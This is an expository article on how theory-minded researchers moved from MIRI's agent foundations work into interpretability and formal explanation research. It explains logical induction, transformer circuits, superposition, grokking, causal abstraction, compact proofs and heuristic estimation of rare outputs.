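# Mechanistic interpretability and singular learning theory as work for mathematicians and physicists in AI safety

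## Agent foundations, and how posts for theorists became scarce

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is one part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. During the 2010s, mathematicians who wanted paid work on alignment looked mainly to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its main subject was agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of how an idealised agent should reason, decide and hold goals. MIRI and its agent foundations team separated in 2024.

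By then other groups were hiring mathematicians and physicists for a different kind of work, on existing neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out what it computes. Others use singular learning theory, from mathematical statistics, or computational mechanics, from physics, to study what networks learn. How far this newer work made up for the lost posts depends on how many jobs it offered and what people do in them.

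### What the theorists did

MIRI made agent foundations a main focus in 2013 and followed with a first research agenda in 2014. The agenda's abstract, reprinted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, lists three problems: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its given goals, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

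In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense" (Soares, 2018). Nobody at MIRI expected a theorem to serve as a blueprint for a machine. Soares's example was infinity, which a student today can discuss coherently, though the best mathematicians of 1700 could not, because later mathematicians worked out the necessary concepts.

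Logical induction is a good example of what MIRI counted as progress. Ordinary probability theory works well for uncertainty about the world, such as whether a coin landed heads, but it handles uncertainty about mathematics badly. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is absurd for anyone who has not computed the digit.

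*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who have not finished computing. It treats the probability of a sentence as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner meets the standard if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited sum. "Efficient" means that a computer can generate the trader's strategy in polynomial time, which roughly means that the number of steps does not explode.

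Suppose that, for every large n, a reasoner charges 20 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader who sells one share for each n at that price pays out on about one in ten, so the average profit is about 10 cents a share and the total grows without limit. A reasoner who meets the standard cannot keep such a price. If late digits of π are hard to predict, its price has to settle near 10 cents, as common sense suggests.

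Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the standard. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader sees nothing worth buying or selling. The procedure merges an endless list of traders into one, taking more of them into account each day, and sets its prices against the merged trader. Any reasoner that meets the standard has beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. But the algorithm's inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources badly, has no way of choosing what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the limit or after a very long wait.

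The other example is the set of open problems in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, through a screen and a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about herself. Theories of rational choice mostly describe Alexei, but any real AI system is in Emmy's position. In MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), understanding agents in Emmy's position became the single central difficulty that researchers across the whole agenda approached from different sides.

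Even a trivial choice goes wrong for Emmy. Offer an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and let it care only about money. If the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will not take some action A, then P(A) = 0, and the expected result of A involves dividing zero by zero. An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for a proof that taking $5 yields more than taking $10. If it finds such a proof it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

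1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" with a false condition is always true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can itself prove this conditional.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that any system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
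5. The agent therefore does find a proof of P, and takes the $5.

Every step of the bad proof is valid. More thinking time does not help the agent, because the long search is how it finds that proof. The agent needs a sound account of what *would* happen if it did something it is not going to do, and no such account existed.

This work attracted mathematicians and logicians, probably because it needed no data and hardly any computing, and drew on provability, fixed points and the foundations of probability. The hard part was often finding a definition worth proving things about. The researchers listed on MIRI's *Our Team* page mostly had these backgrounds. Scott Garrabrant had a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA, Sam Eisenstat had done research in mathematical logic at Waterloo, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley. Abram Demski, whose doctorate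 was in computer science, was closer to an exception.

### How MIRI's demand for theorists fell

Demand for agent foundations researchers was always narrow. MIRI (2018) usually hired them from people it already knew through online forums, local study groups, visits and summer programmes. Soares wrote that the work had required an extremely close match of research taste. He could name only three other dedicated technical alignment teams at the time, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind.

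Agent foundations began to shrink as a share of MIRI's work while MIRI was still growing. In 2017 the institute moved its main effort to a new, mostly unpublished programme that relied heavily on engineering. Soares explained that good engineers could speed up this programme, whereas before MIRI had only known how to make progress with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". By late 2018 it was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace" than for the new work. MIRI's total spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. MIRI (2019) expected its research team, including software engineers, to reach 20 people in February 2020, and planned to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

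That expansion never came. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Some of its staff left, some tried to rescue it and others turned to new experiments. Agent foundations was not part of that failure, but it also lost its prospect of growth. MIRI (2024) dated the scaling back of its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it. Young logicians therefore had little chance of joining in the three years before the team broke up.

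In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. Lisa Thiergart, the research manager, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and she wanted MIRI's research to draw on its agent foundations experience.

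In June MIRI (2024) said that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it legally part of MIRI as a separate group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. A MIRI staff member told a reader that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he himself thought it was good that the field existed.

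Demski was out of work for more than a month afterwards. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) reported that he had applied for grants without success so far and had opened a page for small monthly donations. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat later joined a new team, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026). In 2025, MIRI had a communications team, a governance team and a small amount of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, mostly on work other than alignment research. Its record was $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was at its largest.

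*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an outside estimate, lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten full-time equivalents, ending in 2024. That loss of salaried posts was small compared with the 620 full-time equivalents the same analysis counts across technical AI safety in 2025. Ten is a rough figure, and it leaves out both the jobs that continued growth might have created and short-term places, such as those for the 6 interns and 30 summer fellows MIRI took in the summer of 2018.

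### Neural networks in brief

Neither logical induction nor the five-and-ten problem involves a neural network. The work that later employed mathematicians starts from one.

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its *parameters*. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers h, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters W, adds a further list of parameters b, and replaces any negative result with zero:

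h′ = max(0, Wh + b)

The lists h and h′ are *activations*. If one row of W is (2, −1) and the matching entry of b is 0, the input (3, 1) gives an activation of 5, and the input (1, 3) gives −1, which becomes 0. Activations still vary with the input after training has fixed the parameters.

*Training* is the search for good parameters, and it needs a measure of how bad the current ones are, the *loss*. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 costs about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69. Averaging over the training text gives a single number L(w) for each setting w of all the parameters. Gradient descent then repeats one small step many times:

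w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the text. One can picture L as a landscape with one dimension per network parameter, often billions in total, and training as a walk downhill.

Training a neural network produces an algorithm that no programmer wrote. Anyone with the finished network can read every parameter and activation exactly and still not know how it arrives at its answers. Much of the newer work exists because of this problem.

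Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector and keeps a running vector at every position in the text, the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update, and adds the update back in. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and the layers between them work on each position separately. At the end the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since layers only ever add, the final vector at a position is a plain sum:

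r_final = r_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n

where r_0 is the starting vector and u_i is what layer i contributed. A researcher can therefore ask which layer wrote which part of the answer, and linear algebra is the natural language for asking.

### What would count as making up for the loss

The simplest test is how many jobs, fellowships and grants the new work offered to theory-inclined researchers, people whose training and preference are for proofs, models and concepts over large experiments and engineering. This test is easy to pass because the baseline is about ten salaried posts. A couple of moderately sized teams would be enough, provided they took on such people rather than only welcoming their applications.

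A separate test is whether the work used their mathematical training. An employer may hire a physicist because physicists tend to learn fast, then have her debug training runs, which doesn't use her physics. Job titles and degrees are therefore weak evidence. Work passes the test if the research needs mathematics that an able engineer would not already have.

Another test is whether the new work continues the old questions. Discovering how a network adds two numbers makes no progress on the problem of the $5 bill, but there is some overlap. One of the problems Demski and Garrabrant list is how to search for good solutions without accidentally producing a subsystem with goals of its own. Training is a search of that kind, so one could in principle look for such a subsystem inside a trained network. A programme might well offer many places and demanding mathematics without making progress on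 the old questions, so the three tests need separate verdicts.

Even with good answers to all of them, we would not know what each person would otherwise have done. Suppose ten agent foundations posts disappear and fifty interpretability posts open. The head count is the same whoever fills the new posts. If all fifty go to physicists who would otherwise have stayed in universities, AI safety has gained fifty people and the ten theorists are still looking for work. If ten of the fifty go to the people who would have taken the lost posts, all ten theorists have work.

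Timing does not separate them either, because interpretability teams might have hired the same people whatever MIRI did. Most mathematicians now in interpretability could never have had a post at MIRI to lose, because it hired few theorists, slowly, even in its best-funded years. Those who did lose a post there may not have wanted to move to interpretability. Demski, newly unemployed, expected to continue mainly with agent foundations, on the advice of people inside and outside MIRI. An interpretability job could have replaced his salary, but it would not have let him do the work he wanted to do.

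## 2020–2022: circuits research draws physicists and mathematicians

In 2020 an interpretability team at OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, published a series of articles on *circuits* in the online journal Distill. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that do a recognisable job. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found single neurons that responded to curves and others that responded to dogs' heads. In 2021 Olah co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and his new team tried to find circuits in language models.

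Researchers could often see what a neuron in a vision network did by looking at pictures, but they couldn't do this with transformers. The residual stream doesn't have natural axes, because rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate therefore means nothing by itself. Physicists are used to this situation and usually look for quantities that do not depend on the coordinates, and Olah's team did much the same.

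### Where an attention head looks, and what it copies

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with very small transformers. These had at most two attention layers and none of the MLP layers that normally come between them.

An attention layer consists of several *heads* working in parallel. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, each head computes a key W_K x_j and a value W_V x_j there, and a query W_Q x_i at the current position i. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), averages the values using those weights, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O. Substituting each step into the next gives

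A_ij = softmax over j of x_iᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_j

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's four weight matrices always act in two pairs. The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. Programmers keep the four matrices separate because multiplying them together would make the head far slower to run, but the combined matrices are the ones a person can interpret.

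The same trick works on a whole model. Let t_j be a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token stands at position j, let W_E be the matrix that turns a token into its starting vector, and let W_U be the one that turns the final vector into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A one-layer model then computes

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. Each term is a path from an input token to an output score. The first is a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a table of its own, which lists how much an earlier token raises or lowers every candidate for the next one. Rotating the residual stream leaves all these tables unchanged.

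Even this small model makes predictable errors. One head, for example, might help with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At the word "in" or "at", the query-key matrix directs the head back to "keep", and the output-value matrix then raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". Because the output-value matrix acts only on "keep", it has the same effect whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables.

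With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries, so they tried summarising it with eigenvalues. If M is a head's table and Mv = λv for some positive λ, then v is a weighted set of tokens that raises the scores of those same tokens, which is a reasonable definition of copying. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in one single-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. The test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' scores for themselves.

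Hardly any of this algebra was new, as the paper acknowledged. Its novelty lay in using the algebra to take a model apart.

### Two heads that make an induction head

A second layer lets heads build on the output of heads in the first. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, explained the main example with his own name in a podcast interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. "Nanda" is normally an unlikely word after "Neel", but it becomes very likely in a text that has already contained "Neel Nanda". To predict it, a head at the later "Neel" has to find the token that followed the earlier "Neel". A single layer cannot do this, because the key at each position depends only on that position's token, so the key at "Nanda" contains no information about the "Neel" before it.

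Two heads in successive layers solve the problem. The first attends one step back at every position and writes what it finds into the residual stream, so the stream at "Nanda" now carries a trace of "Neel". The second head, at the later "Neel", searches for keys that match "Neel". Its keys come from the altered stream, so the best match is at "Nanda", and its output-value matrix copies that token into the prediction. Multiplying out the path gives the part of the attention score that does the work:

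score(i, j) ≈ t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

Here W_OV^prev belongs to the first head and W_QK to the second. The formula compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If the matrix in brackets has large entries where the two tokens are the same, the second head can continue any sequence that has already occurred. Elhage and colleagues called such a head an *induction head*. They called the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the same kind of link through queries and values.

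They tested the account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where no knowledge of English could help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The account also implies that the matching matrix and the copying matrix should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head they did. The team had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but the strength of that link gives no reason to expect a positive sign, so the selection does not explain the result. A later correction fixed a bug that had distorted one diagram, and the new version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

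Nanda told the podcast AXRP that induction heads occurred in every transformer the team had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. He later found them in a model with 70 billion. This was encouraging for people trained to start with the simplest system that shows an effect, because a mechanism worked out by hand in a two-layer toy model also appeared in models thousands of times more complex.

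### Five features in two dimensions

The attention-only models left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a real transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress on these layers, where many neurons responded to several unrelated things. They suspected the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

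Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which they could watch it happen. The input x is a list of n features, most of them zero at any one time. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction W_i that the network gives to feature i. Entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product W_i · W_j, which measures how much feature j contributes to the reading for feature i. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′.

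With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active 5% of the time, the trained network arranged its directions as a regular pentagon. Suppose each direction has length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Now switch on feature 1 at full strength, leave the rest off, and set b to zero. The five readings are

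before ReLU: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

after ReLU: 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31

The large negative overlaps disappear completely and only the small positive ones remain. The total squared error falls from 1.5 to 0.19.

A network could instead give two features a dimension each and leave out the other three. Its error would then be 1 whenever one of the omitted features was active, or 0.6 on average across the five. With ReLU, the pentagon's error is much lower than that, but without ReLU it is 1.5, which is why a purely linear network never uses superposition.

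Another arrangement comes closer to matching the pentagon. A network can place four features in two opposite pairs and drop the fifth. Opposite directions overlap by −1, which ReLU removes, so the average error is 0.2, slightly higher than the pentagon's. If one feature becomes rare enough, dropping it gives the lower error, and in the experiments the pentagon did collapse abruptly into two pairs. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, in which the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another at the point where their errors are equal.

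A negative bias b can remove the leftover 0.31. Setting b to −0.45 and lengthening every direction to 1.20 gives a reading of 1 for feature 1 and 0 for its neighbours, but a feature at half strength then reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. Training produced a slight negative bias as a compromise between these errors.

The arrangement fails badly when the wrong features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both at full strength and no bias, the network outputs only 0.19 for each of them, but 0.62 for feature 2, which is off. If each feature is active 5% of the time, though, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. When features are rare, the benefit of superposition outweighs these occasional errors.

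Elhage and colleagues described much of this in the language of physics. They drew phase diagrams, and they compared the packing of features to the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. They also defined the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. In the pentagon this comes to 1/2.5, or two fifths, as it should for five features in two dimensions. In larger toy models the shares clustered at simple fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs. The plateaus reminded the team, "very vaguely", of the fractional quantum Hall effect, in which an electrical property of a thin layer sticks at simple fractions. They also warned that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to the toy.

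*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) extended the toy model to networks that memorise a limited set of examples, and other researchers have since proved theorems about superposition. In work on real language models, sparse autoencoders and then circuit tracing replaced toy models, as Anthropic's list of the team's publications shows.

### An addition algorithm made of waves

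Nanda left Anthropic and worked independently for a time. His best-known result from that period is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP layer, on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. For thousands of passes through the data, the network got those pairs right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes, it learned to answer nearly all the pairs correctly. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

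To find out what the network had learned, Nanda took a Fourier transform of its weights, which rewrites them as sums of waves running through the numbers 0 to 112. Almost all of the possible waves were missing. The network relied on five frequencies, and at each of them it used the trigonometry of a circle. Write w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k. The network turns a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, and combines them with the school identity

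cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its partner for the sine. It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because subtracting 113 means going round the circle a whole number of times. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely below the right one. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong values of c, so adding five waves makes the right answer stand out.

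The evidence for this reading is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the five frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70%. The five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, correspond to ten directions in the MLP layer's activations. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from almost nothing to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 possible answers.

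Knowing the algorithm also let them watch it form. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. It then gradually built the wave mechanism until about pass 9,400, while its results on unseen pairs stayed poor. After that it shed the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The sudden jump therefore came at the end of a slow internal change. But they could not have predicted when it would come, and the analysis took a great deal of manual work on one small task.

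Later work has extended and complicated the result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the idea to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of rearranging a set of objects, with matrices in place of angles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. Another team proved that the wave solution maximises the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in another type of network.

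### The appeal to mathematicians

An able engineer, who will know eigenvalues and Fourier transforms, can do most of this mathematics. The extension to other groups is an exception because it uses representation theory, which few people outside mathematics and physics learn. Otherwise, mathematical training probably helped more with choosing what to compute than with computing it. Nanda had not expected to find Fourier transforms inside the network, but someone who knows the trigonometric identities well is more likely to recognise them in the weights.

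Nanda's route into the field illustrates what else attracted people. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in about 2020. He told The Inside View that he had long thought of alignment as a remote problem about which people only proved "random useless theorems". He did three internships, including one on "mathsy theory stuff" at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but none suited him. He was drawn to Olah's field because one could look inside a network and find answers, and because so few people worked on it that a newcomer might become a leading researcher within a year.

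He was also impatient with pure theory. He warned, fairly, that people who come to alignment through abstract arguments tend to build elegant toy models and never check them against real language models. Researchers in the field welcomed mathematicians but expected them to run experiments.

Nanda told AXRP that the study of how performance grows with model size resembled statistical physics, because it averages over countless small interactions, whereas interpretability zooms in on details. Josh Batson of Anthropic's interpretability team has a mathematics doctorate from MIT and did biological research earlier, according to What's Your Problem's *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*. In *Interpretability*, a talk to mathematicians, Batson (2026) instead distinguished untrained networks from trained ones. He compared untrained networks to physical systems, which field theory and random matrices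 can describe, and trained networks to living things, full of accidents of their history. On that view, a physicist's tools fit best before training, when an interpretability researcher has little to find. Batson added that there is still no strong theory of how the structures in trained networks arise.

### Who joined the early team

In July 2023 Olah publicly invited applications to his team at Anthropic. He wrote that most members had come from other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering. He asked for deep scientific or engineering experience and some real engagement with the subject, such as having replicated a published result.

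This is good evidence that a physicist or mathematician without a career in machine learning could join the team, but much weaker evidence of how many did. Olah gave no numbers, and "most" would still be true if the majority had been software engineers. He was also recruiting, so he had reason to stress the team's openness, and such a post includes only successful applicants. The team was not unusual within Anthropic, where about half of the technical staff arrived with no machine-learning experience, according to the company's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

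A participant in the same exchange said in an aside that the proportion of former physicists at Anthropic was "ridiculous" and that three of the seven founders had physics doctorates. The three are probably Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, judging by the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* and *Jared Kaplan* and NeuronFeed's *Sam McCandlish*. Kaplan had spent 15 years as a theoretical physicist in universities, but he and McCandlish were known in AI for measuring how performance grows with scale, and none of the three was hired to do interpretability. Their backgrounds may have made the company more willing to hire physicists, but their own positions do not count as posts for theorists.

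One member of the team marked the occasion with a public thread about having left astronomy for interpretability a year earlier. This was almost certainly Adam Jermyn, who worked on the evolution of stars at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022 and then became an independent researcher on AI interpretability and safety, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists him at Anthropic. Jermyn writes on his website that he expects advanced AI to transform the world soon and wants that to go well. He also co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a conceptual paper on alignment, so he was able to do theoretical safety work but chose a job in interpretability.

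Other physicists moved for different reasons. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) describes leaving a theoretical physics postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic, mostly to find a field with more opportunities for young people. Yao moved to Google DeepMind within about a year.

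## From 2022: formal accounts of what explains a network

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for their account of modular addition, because the network's loss fell when they removed everything the account left out. But they had no general rule for deciding how much evidence was enough, or for comparing their account with a rival. A claim such as "this head copies names" might hold on a hundred test sentences and fail on the next. From about 2022, several groups tried to state exactly when a claim about a network's mechanism explains its behavior, and how to score the explanation. These questions resemble older ones in logic, complexity theory and probability, and they attracted people trained in those subjects.

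### Swapping activations between two runs

Causal abstraction is closest to the experiments that circuits researchers already ran. It treats both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, in which each variable depends on others. The explanation is a much smaller model, and the researcher matches each of its variables with a group of activations in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Roughly, the small model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the small model always has the same effect as making the matching change to the network's activations.

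Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and someone claims that it first computes S = x + y, stores S in a certain group of activations, and then adds z. To test the claim, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then copies that group of activations from the second run into the first. This is an *interchange intervention*. If the claim is right, the first run now has S = 9 but still has z = 3, so the network should output 12, which neither input produces on its own.

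The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted. At 100%, the small model exactly abstracts the network, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and a lower score measures how closely it approximates the network. For large language models, researchers can realistically aim only for an approximation.

S is often not located in any particular group of neurons, because the residual stream has no natural axes. The theory therefore lets the researcher apply any reversible transformation to the activations, swap one of the resulting coordinates, and then undo the transformation.

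This freedom creates a serious problem, because a complicated enough translation can perform the computation attributed to the network. Early activations usually still determine x, y and z, so a translation could compute x + y and use the result as a new coordinate, alongside y and z. Setting that coordinate to 9 in the first run and translating back gives the activations for the input (7, 2, 3). Any network that adds correctly then outputs 12, whether or not it ever computes x + y. Allowing only simple translations, such as rotations, would make the score meaningful, but only if networks store their variables in such a simple way, which the theory cannot guarantee.

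The network's size is less of an obstacle to the test itself, since each swap takes only a few runs of it. But someone has to propose the small model first, and that is hard for most of what a language model does.

### Proofs about the largest number in a list

Even after many swaps succeed, one could still fail on an untried input, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to measure how well they understood a network. They trained small transformers on Max-of-K, the task of naming the largest of K numbers, and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

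One proof consists of running the model on every possible list, which requires no understanding of how the model works. The result is exact, but with four numbers between 0 and 63 there are 64⁴ lists, nearly 17 million. A language model has far too many possible inputs for the same proof to ever finish.

A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. Suppose the model has a single attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies it. Leaving positions aside, an attention score depends only on the current token and the token it is compared with. A proof can therefore go through every combination of a current token, a largest number and a smaller rival, and record the smallest gap between the two scores. There are 64³ combinations, about 262,000. If the gap is never below 5, the largest number in any list of four gets at least

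1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.98

of the attention. A separate check on the head's copying table then shows whether the other 2% could change the answer. This proof has 64 times fewer cases to check, but its bound is looser. It has to allow for the worst possible rival in all three other places at once, so it gives the model no credit for some lists that the model gets right.

Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds, with four values of K. They measured each proof's length and the tightness of its bound. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Length and tightness can therefore be used to score an explanation without relying on whether a person finds it convincing.

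The method is limited by what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A researcher might describe a matrix as a simple pattern plus small leftovers. The leftovers follow no pattern that could shorten the proof, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. A hundred leftovers of size 0.01 could add up to 1, so the proof must allow for an error of 1, even though the total would typically be only about 0.1 if their signs were unrelated. Such errors compound from one step to the next, which makes it doubtful that the method can work for a large model.

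### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, want a precise theory of how to guess a quantity without a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common habit in number theory, which is to guess an answer by treating quantities as independent when nobody knows of a connection between them. The paper credits Terence Tao with an earlier statement of this principle. It poses the open problem of finding a *heuristic estimator*, a general procedure that turns a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it into a best guess, without accepting spurious arguments. Unlike a proved result, the guess may change when someone supplies another argument.

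A small circuit shows how this works. Let x, y and z be fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and consider

(x ∧ y) ∧ (x ∧ z)

where ∧ means "and". Each inner gate is true with probability 1/4. If the gates were independent, both would be true with probability 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the expression is true exactly when all three bits are 1. The first estimate went wrong because x feeds both gates, and the correction is their covariance. For a given x, each gate is true with probability x/2, and the two are then independent. Their covariance is therefore the variance of x/2, which is 1/16, and

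1/4 · 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8

In a larger circuit there are many such connections. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes an estimator that first assumes all the parts are independent, then updates its estimate as it learns of dependencies. An explanation of a network would then be whatever information brings the estimate close to the truth. Logical induction also dealt with reasonable uncertainty about facts that follow from arithmetic, but ARC wanted estimates for particular computations, and eventually for neural networks.

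### Outputs too rare to sample

The practical motive is that a model might do something catastrophic too rarely for any test to catch. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million samples in total.

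Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried this on language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), where the rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. This approach will probably fail if such inputs are very hard to find.

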